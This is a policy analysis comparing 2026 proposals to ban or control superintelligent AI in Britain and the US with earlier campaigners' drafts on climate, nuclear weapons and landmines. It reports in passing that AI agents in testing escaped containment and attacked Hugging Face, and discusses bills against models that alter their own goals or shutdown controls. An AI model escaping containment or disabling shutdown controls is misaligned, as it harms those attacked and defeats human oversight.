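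This partly grants the second of the two requests that the September letter made to Burnham. He is seeking an international agreement through the G20, as the signatories wanted, but one on how to build powerful AI safely instead of one to stop building it. If nobody can show how to control a system that improves itself, a strict reading of the first guardrail would rule out such systems, while a vague reading would let every company claim that it already complies.

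The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still not law at that point. Burnham's office summarised its rules on essential services, data centres and incident reports but did not mention the power to inspect AI developers, so it is uncertain whether the bill still includes that clause.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

American lawmakers had also begun proposing AI measures before the summer. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) dates from 25 March. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public investment fund.

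Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president suggested that Astra might be as capable as a person at most kinds of work. Axios calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors published only a summary at first, then gave the bill to the Associated Press and unveiled it on 23 September.

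Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The department would monitor models from the start of their development, and a board of outside experts would advise it.

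The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly the government could set up a department. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after its founding law in 2002, but it took over existing agencies. This department would need to hire people who understand advanced AI, most of whom work for the AI companies. A president could also shorten the pause by appointing a friendly secretary and quickly issuing weak rules, or prolong it by delaying them. MIRI's proposed halt avoids this problem because it would end only when both the United States and China agreed.

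An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, compared with life in prison under the British bill. A company would face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors' summary does not define the term, which normally means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that is a far harsher penalty than the British bill's fine of 10% of turnover. A court might be reluctant to impose it, because it would hurt customers and shareholders as well as the people responsible.

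The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide and to use export controls for the same purpose. The two could conflict, because China would have to join any effective agreement and export controls on chips are one of its main complaints against the United States. But the controls could also persuade countries to join, as in MIRI's draft, where only members may buy AI chips.

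Sanders and Casar argue that they are only holding AI companies to their word. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. The incidents suggest that those safeguards were inadequate. But the companies promised to stop particular systems that they judged too dangerous, while the bill would stop all advanced development before the systems are judged.

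Neither the release nor the summary credits anyone outside Congress with writing the bill. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons, but that doesn't mean it helped write this one. The clearest outside support came from individuals, including current employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who made clear that he was not speaking for his employer, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe.

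### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, described another bill to CNBC on 28 September. It would ban models that repeatedly improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

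The agency would license the training and deployment of advanced models, and regulate the chips. Independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory and report directly to the agency. Standards would cover closed test environments, keeping computers off the internet and emergency shutdown. Employees who disabled these protections could face criminal charges, as could anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system.

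Stan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as the agency's main concern. If the bill names only those four, it will not cover Meta, which the Sanders release includes among the companies whose AI has attacked others. Defining covered companies by what their models can do or how much computation the models used would avoid this.

Two of the other provisions would do little against the worst risks. One makes it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI that destroys civilian populations, but the threat of a trial is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to risk that or doesn't believe it will happen. The other requires companies to carry extensive liability insurance. Like PauseAI UK's liability law, this would mainly encourage companies to guard against smaller disasters.

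Khanna said he based the bill on talks with the non-profits METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems get out of control. He wants it to "give voice to the AI safety community". This is the most direct link between MIRI and an American bill, though talks with a legislator don't amount to drafting the bill. The bill also differs a lot from what MIRI wants. Khanna's agency could allow a company to resume work on self-improving AI, perhaps within a year or two, while MIRI would keep the ban in place until alignment was solved.

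| Bill | Author | Known advisers or supporters | Lawmakers named as sponsors | Last clear status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK) | ControlAI | More than 70 MPs and peers | Sobel | Introduced 8 September; second reading due 13 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Not stated | Some AI company employees | Sanders and Casar | Unveiled 23 September |
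| Human Control Over AI Act (US) | Not stated | METR, MIRI and Palisade Research consulted | Khanna | Planned, with a summary, on 29 September |

### The White House and the critics

Neither American bill has much chance in its present form. Republicans control Congress, and ABC News notes that lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

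President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including some from Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk. His tone softened during the autumn. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In November he told foreign leaders that the technology's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). If Trump vetoed a ban, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

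Some on the right might listen. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, who already shared his opposition to data centres. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressive Democrats want the party's potential presidential candidates to make the issue a priority. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, released a plan to regulate AI in September, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered faster work on a law requiring independent oversight of AI companies. A bill that fails in this Congress could still influence what a candidate promises for 2028.

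Some of the critics want stricter regulation of a different kind. Some told Axios that talk of apocalypse is another form of advertising for the AI industry, and that politicians should deal with AI's current effects on people. Breese gives examples of present harm, such as a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have led to a military confrontation. But the two concerns overlap, because auditors who inspect a model before release can look for ordinary faults as well as signs that it might escape. An outright ban on superintelligence is harder to defend as a response to present harms, because it would not affect the systems that soldiers and doctors already use.

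Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the bill would catch those systems too.

### How much time did the early draft save?

OpenAI's breach became public between July 1 and July 28, so the time from disclosure to each later step is known only as a range.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach became public |
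|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's full text is online | By 22 May | At least 40 days before |
| Sobel announces his bill | By 28 July | 27 at most |
| Sanders and Casar announce theirs | 3 September | 37 to 64 |
| Sobel introduces his bill | 8 September | 42 to 69 |
| Sanders and Casar unveil their text | 23 September | 57 to 84 |
| Khanna describes his bill | 28 September | 62 to 89 |

Sobel introduced his bill in the Commons fifteen days before the Americans unveiled theirs, a small gain for a text that had been ready since May. He could hardly have gone faster, because Parliament doesn't sit for most of August. But the Ten Minute Rule required only a title, so he could have introduced the bill without a finished text. The Americans seem to have had no published draft to start from, although their staff may have been working on one privately.

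Because the text was finished, reporters and lawyers could also describe particular offences and penalties on the day Sobel spoke, and the signatories of the September letter knew what they were supporting. Sobel could make his announcement within weeks of the breach without first finding someone to write a 42-section law. An MP has a small staff and no access to the government's drafters, so a ready-made bill probably matters more to a British backbencher than to an American senator.

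### Would the bills have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

The texts written before the attack cover it poorly. ControlAI's bill does not apply to work done entirely abroad, so it would not have covered the test if OpenAI ran it in the United States. Sobel's data centre clause applies only to AI that the public or essential services can use, and these agents were still in testing. MIRI's treaty might have prevented the attack by stopping OpenAI from training such capable models, but once the models existed, it would have let the company keep running them at a monitored site.

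Of the three bills, Khanna's plan most closely matches what went wrong in July. It deals with closed test environments, internet access and shutdown controls, all of which failed or were missing, and an auditor inside OpenAI might have noticed the breach sooner than the two weeks it took. It was also the last of the three to appear, so Khanna already knew what had gone wrong.

Campaigners can reply that the attack was a symptom of a deeper problem, and that better test environments would not help much against a system intelligent enough to escape any of them. On the day Sanders unveiled his bill, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI urged governments to prohibit superintelligence instead of waiting for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). The campaigners' reply is a good argument for a ban, but a minister who has just read about a hacking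 incident will find it easier to require more secure test environments, which the incident supports more directly.

### Attention or outcome

The incidents clearly increased attention, bringing a subject that the House of Lords had discussed quietly in January to the front pages by September. They also gave Sobel and Sanders their main examples. It is harder to show that they caused the bills, because Sobel already wanted a ban, ControlAI already had one for him to introduce, and Sanders had been campaigning against the AI companies for months. A British bill would probably have come without the breach, perhaps a little later and with fewer signatures on the letter.

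The change in British government policy is better evidence that events can alter an outcome, but the July breach was not the only cause. Burnham had just formed his Cabinet that month and had a G20 presidency to plan. In his November statement, he cited his talks with AISI and the companies, and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected people had carried out using AI tools. He did not mention Hugging Face. Ministers had also been considering narrower national security measures since at least 8 September, before most of the later incidents came to light.

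After the crisis, politicians with the power to act moved towards testing, reporting and international standards. Of the campaigners' texts, the small amendments to the cyber security bill were closest to what the government eventually proposed, but MPs had already let them drop in June, a few weeks before the attack.

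## What became of campaigners' drafts in other fields

No government has adopted any of the AI drafts, but campaigners in other fields have been writing bills and treaties for decades. Two British climate bills and draft treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines show what can happen to such texts. These four cases are well documented partly because they were prominent, and most campaigners' drafts leave little trace, so we can't use them to estimate how often drafts succeed. They are more useful for learning which parts of a draft officials kept and what made them act.

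### Two pages that led to the Climate Change Act

In late 2004 Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams of the environmental group Friends of the Earth came up with a different way to limit Britain's emissions. Emissions had stopped falling, and Worthington blamed the way the government set targets. A target for a single year, such as a 20% cut by 2010, doesn't limit what a country emits in other years. She wanted a limit on total emissions for each period up to 2050.

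Williams turned this into a two-page bill in early 2005. Every year, the government would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3% and report to Parliament, and ministers would lose pay if they repeatedly failed. Friends of the Earth's *History of the Big Ask* equates this with an 80% cut by 2050, though 3% a year from 2005 comes to about 75%. The bill left open how to make the cuts, so MPs could support it whether or not they favoured nuclear power.

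Three senior backbenchers, one from each main party, introduced the bill in April 2005. A general election was a month away, so there was no time to pass it, and the campaigners didn't expect it to pass. Friends of the Earth had already tried private members' bills on home energy and road traffic, with much less success, and this time it wanted the government to introduce its own bill.

Friends of the Earth used its draft climate bill to recruit MPs in a campaign called The Big Ask. MPs showed their support by signing an early day motion. The Commons hardly ever debates these motions, and a signature had no more legal force than one on ControlAI's pledge. *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, reports that about 200 postcards from constituents seemed to be enough to persuade an MP. By November 2006, 130,000 people had contacted their MPs, or about 200 per constituency,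 and 412 of the 646 MPs had signed. ControlAI's British supporters have sent roughly fifteen emails per constituency.

Competition between the parties then changed the government's position. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, had rejected the idea of a climate bill in 2005, and her successor, David Miliband, was unconvinced at first. But David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, was using the environment to change his party's image. On 1 September 2006 he called for a bill alongside the director of Friends of the Earth, and the Liberal Democrats backed one the same day. Miliband said privately that Labour couldn't be "the only party not supporting this idea", and within six weeks he had promised a law.

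Officials wrote a new bill, and Miliband recruited Worthington to help. The campaigners got much of what they had asked for in 2005 and in later lobbying.

| What Friends of the Earth wanted | What the 2008 Act contains |
|---|---|
| Limits on total emissions over time | Carbon budgets, each covering five years |
| A binding cut every year | An expected range for each year, which does not bind |
| An 80% cut by 2050 | Included, although the government first proposed 60% |
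| International flights and shipping | Ministers must consider these emissions when setting budgets, but could decide later whether to count them in full |
| Annual reports to Parliament | Included |
| Cuts in ministers' pay | Not included |

The independent committee that advises on the carbon budgets came from a rival draft that Cameron published in October 2006. The committee later recommended the 80% target, which more than 80 Labour MPs had also demanded. The campaigners did not have a majority for everything they wanted. *Climate Change Bill* (2007), a motion asking for a tougher law, collected 260 signatures, but MPs withdrew five of them. The Commons approved the final bill by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008, three and a half years after the two-page draft.

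Childs helped to run the campaign, so the article's praise for it warrants some caution. But Miliband publicly credited Friends of the Earth with a big role, and the BBC's political editor said that ministers dismissed the idea until Cameron took it up. Little of the draft's wording survived, but its central idea did, partly because Worthington went to work for the government. By then she thought annual targets, which her former colleagues were still demanding, were a distraction from that idea.

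The same campaign failed in Hungary, where more than 400 groups and parliament's environment committee supported a draft climate bill. The fossil fuel industry opposed it, and the government withdrew it just before the April 2010 election. By then, the financial crisis had made climate change a lower priority across Europe.

### A climate bill without a government

Zero Hour has campaigned much longer for its climate bill, which has not become law. The Green MP Caroline Lucas introduced the first version in 2020. Alex Sobel, who later introduced ControlAI's bill, led a cross-party effort to reintroduce the climate bill in March 2024 as the Climate and Nature Bill, according to Zero Hour's *What has nature ever done for us?*.

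In January 2025 the Climate and Nature Bill had a better chance than Sobel's AI bill has had. Roz Savage, a Liberal Democrat, had priority for a Friday debate, and told MPs that "world-leading climate scientists, ecologists and conservationists" had drafted the text (Hansard (2025)). The government would not let it progress, and a last-minute deal deferred the vote (BusinessGreen, *Vote on landmark Climate and Nature Bill deferred after last-minute deal*). By Zero Hour's own account, ministers promised more work on restoring nature, on the emissions from goods that Britain consumes, on public participation, and on the role of two official advisory bodies. The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, also promised to deliver the bill's aims "in legislation".

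By the end of 2025 the campaign had gained some meetings with ministers and an annual ministerial statement on climate and nature, which Zero Hour's *2025 in review* calls a key win. The bill itself had lapsed by 13 May 2026, when a King's Speech opened a new session of Parliament, although the encyclopedia article *Climate and Nature Bill* gives 29 May as its next date.

Zero Hour now promotes a "Nature + National Security Bill" and lists 192 MPs as supporters, about 30% of the Commons. Its *Mobilise in your constituency* names Andy Burnham, then a mayor, among the backers of the earlier bill. Burnham is now prime minister, and there is no sign that his government has adopted it. ControlAI's supporters should therefore be careful about assuming that a politician who backs a proposal will act on it once in office.

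It is hard to be sure why this campaign has done worse than The Big Ask. It never had the support of a majority of MPs, and no opposition leader has used the bill to embarrass the government as Cameron did. The campaign also asks for more, since its bill covers nature as well as climate. Britain already has a climate law, so ministers can refuse a new one without seeming to ignore the problem.

### A model treaty on nuclear weapons

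The closest precedent for MIRI's agreement is the model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which a group of lawyers, doctors and scientists published in April 1997. Peter Weiss, one of the drafters, explains in *Taking the Law Seriously* (2011) that they wanted to prove such a treaty was feasible and didn't expect states to sign their text as it stood. Some of them played sceptics while the others defended each clause. Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Weapons Convention* adds a purpose that MIRI shares, which is to prepare for a time when there is political will to negotiate.

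The model set out how to get rid of every nuclear weapon in fifteen years. The revised version of 2007 has five stages:

1. Within one year, states disable their weapons and take them off alert.
2. Within two years, they remove the weapons from the places where they could use them.
3. After five years, the United States and Russia may keep up to 1,000 warheads each, and China, France and Britain 100 each.
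4. After ten years, the limits fall to 50 and 10.
5. After fifteen years, no warheads remain.

Under the treaty, an international agency would carry out inspections, and members of the public could report violations. No state could withdraw. The treaty would take effect only once all the nuclear-armed states, and at least forty others with reactors or nuclear programmes, had ratified it. The drafters put brackets around details they couldn't settle. Weiss later worried that so many stages could turn into "a progression to infinity".

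Costa Rica had the United Nations circulate the model nuclear weapons convention in 1997, and a decade later Costa Rica and Malaysia had it circulate a revised version. The UN Secretary-General called the model "a good point of departure". In December 2009, 124 governments, including nuclear-armed China, India and Pakistan, voted to start negotiating a convention at once, but no such negotiations followed. Costa Rica and Malaysia were still presenting the model in 2013, as a United Nations working paper shows.

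In 2017 more than 120 governments agreed a treaty without any of the nuclear-armed states. Costa Rica's ambassador chaired the talks and circulated the official first draft, the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). The final treaty bans much the same acts as the model, including making, testing, possessing and threatening to use the weapons. It drops the model's fifteen-year timetable and leaves for later both the deadline for destroying weapons and the choice of a body to verify their destruction. It needed only fifty ratifications to take effect, and did so in 2021.

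The treaty banning nuclear weapons has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica (2026), but none of them has nuclear weapons. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members' first review conference ended on 4 December with an agreement to help victims of nuclear use and testing. The members put off creating a trust fund to pay for that help.

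The 2017 treaty could take effect without the nuclear-armed states, whose participation the 1997 model had required. No nuclear-armed state has yet given up a warhead because of either text. Supporters hope that the ban will slowly make the weapons shameful, but it may take much longer to judge whether it has.

### Landmines and the governments that wanted a ban

In May 1996, talks in Geneva on landmines produced only modest limits because every state had to agree. Canada then invited governments that supported a ban to Ottawa in October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins, 1998) reports that this surprised the campaigners as much as the diplomats, but that the campaigners supported Axworthy immediately.

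Austria's government wrote the text of the mine ban treaty and had circulated a first draft by November. Nine other countries, including Canada, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, helped promote the effort (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Adoption of the Convention*). In February 1997 officials from 111 states discussed the draft in Vienna and raised so many objections that Austria had to start revising it (Walkling, 1997, *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines*). *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) follows the text from there to its adoption in Oslo in September. Maslen and Herby both attended the Oslo talks for the Red Cross.

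| Subject | Austria's first draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying stockpiles | Within one year, or two with a deferral | Within four years |
| Clearing mines from the ground | Within five years, or seven with an extension | Within ten years, with extensions of up to ten more |
| Definition of a banned mine | "Primarily" designed for a person to set off | The word "primarily" is gone |
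| Trying offenders | Any member must be able to try serious cases, wherever they happened | Each member punishes offences by its own people or on its territory |
| Leaving | 90 days' notice | Six months' notice, and not during a war |
| Taking effect | After 40 ratifications | After 40 ratifications |

Governments got more time, but they kept the ban absolute and closed a loophole in the definition. Drafters of an AI treaty could plan for a similar bargain. MIRI, for instance, could offer a longer deadline for moving chips into monitored sites but refuse to loosen the training limit.

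The voting rules also protected the text. In Oslo a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute, and only governments that had already endorsed the aim of a ban could vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, and the others refused. In the final hours Canada supported giving the Americans more time, and Canadian campaigners publicly accused it of selling out. Peace Magazine notes that Russia, India and Pakistan came to such meetings only as observers and that China took no part.

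Austrian officials wrote the treaty, so it is generous to say that the campaigners could claim to have drafted it, as one scholar quoted by Collins does. But the campaigners had demanded a treaty without exceptions and got one, and the chair of Mines Action Canada, a coalition of campaign groups, sat on the Canadian delegation. The campaigners had also created the public pressure that let Canada's foreign ministry overrule its defence ministry.

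It helped that mines mattered little to most armies. Military experts working for the Red Cross examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major part in deciding the winner.

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, which took effect in March 1999. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, Russia and China never joined, but for years the countries that stayed out also largely avoided using mines.

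Russia's war against Ukraine has put the Mine Ban Treaty under strain. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left. Ukraine can't leave during a war, so it says it has "suspended" its membership, which legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the highest total since 2020. That is still far below the late-1990s estimate of 26,000 a year, although the two figures were counted differently. The treaty achieved a lot without the great powers, but members bordering a hostile great power left when they thought they might need mines.

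### What the AI drafts have in common with these

Four conditions come up repeatedly in these cases.

| Text | Sponsoring government | Majority support | Narrow demand | Consent of the states that matter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask climate bill | Britain, from late 2006 | 412 of 646 MPs | Yes | Not needed for a British law | Became a stronger, longer Act in 3.5 years |
| Climate and Nature Bill | None | 192 of 650 MPs | No | Not needed for a British law | No law after six years |
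| Model nuclear convention | Costa Rica and Malaysia | 124 governments voted for talks | No | No | A shorter treaty after 20 years, without the nuclear powers |
| Landmine treaty | Austria, Canada and others | 122 signatories | Yes | Only in part | In force after 28 months |
| MIRI's agreement | None | None yet | No | Needs both the United States and China | No negotiations |
| ControlAI's bill | None | Fewer than 50 MPs, for a milder pledge | Only in its aim | Not needed for a British law | Introduced, but the government refused it |

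Both texts that succeeded had a sponsoring government, though Costa Rica's long support for the model nuclear weapons convention shows that a sponsor may only keep a draft alive. MIRI's agreement has no sponsor. The two governments it is written for are the hardest to persuade, but a smaller country could have the text circulated at the UN or host a first meeting. Canada is a plausible candidate because it played this role for the landmine treaty, and ControlAI already calls on it to negotiate a verified ban in its Canadian pledge. Burnham would also like Britain to lead on AI, but towards a compact on controlling powerful systems rather than a ban.

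ControlAI has the support of dozens of MPs, while the climate campaign The Big Ask had hundreds. The number may matter less than who the supporters are. Cameron's support changed Labour's mind because Labour was afraid of losing votes over the climate. No leader of a large British party has yet backed a ban on superintelligence. American progressives who want the issue in the 2028 presidential race are trying to create similar competition for votes.

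The 2005 climate bill and the landmine treaty each made a narrow demand that an MP could explain in one sentence. MIRI's agreement also has to restrict chips, factories and research. ControlAI's bill has a simple aim but 42 sections. The shutdown clause for data centres and Representative Greg Casar's idea of a bill about self-improving AI alone are closer to these successful examples. But drafters can't always simplify this way. Friends of the Earth could let later governments decide how to cut emissions, whereas a criminal ban that left "superintelligence" undefined would be unusable.

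Collins quotes the Canadian disarmament expert Douglas Roche, who thought landmines were almost peripheral to the security of major governments while nuclear weapons were central. Advanced AI is becoming central too, so the nuclear precedent is more relevant than the landmine one. AI also earns money, which neither weapon does for most governments. MIRI was probably right to design its treaty around the two leading countries, but this lets either of them block the treaty from taking effect, a problem it shares with the 1997 model nuclear weapons convention.

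### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is that a partial success may achieve less for AI than for landmines or climate change. Every mine a country destroys is one that can't injure a child, and every tonne of carbon dioxide Britain avoids emitting slightly reduces warming, whatever Russia or China does. If the campaigners are right about superintelligence, one developer outside the agreement could cause the whole catastrophe, so a treaty among a hundred countries with few AI chips would do much less good than the landmine treaty did. It could still help if those countries refused to host data centres, or if one of them was the Netherlands, the home of ASML, which makes machines needed to produce advanced chips.

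Inspections matter more for an AI treaty than they did for the landmine ban. In 1997 the Red Cross advised governments not to let arguments about inspections delay that ban, because armies had mostly respected earlier bans that had no inspections. This was good advice for landmines, whose use leaves victims and craters as evidence. A secret training run leaves no such evidence, so an AI treaty without inspections would give rivals little reason to trust each other.

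Landmines also had thousands of victims whom campaigners could bring to meet ministers. The case against superintelligence depends on a prediction, and the hacking incidents of 2026 are only indirect evidence for it. In one encouraging exception, governments agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before such weapons had come into use. Maslen and Herby thought it a hopeful precedent for acting early. But few armies had much use for a laser that only blinded people, so they lost very little by giving it up.

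MIRI's training ceiling would become less strict during negotiations as algorithms improved, a problem the landmine ban did not face because a mine built in 1999 was as dangerous as one built in 1996. The landmine treaty took effect 29 months after Axworthy's invitation, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. If an AI treaty took as long, and algorithms improved at the estimated sixfold a year, the ceiling would have to fall about 75-fold, to roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, to be as strict when the treaty took effect as when talks began. Negotiators would do better to agree on a formula for lowering the ceiling than on a fixed number.
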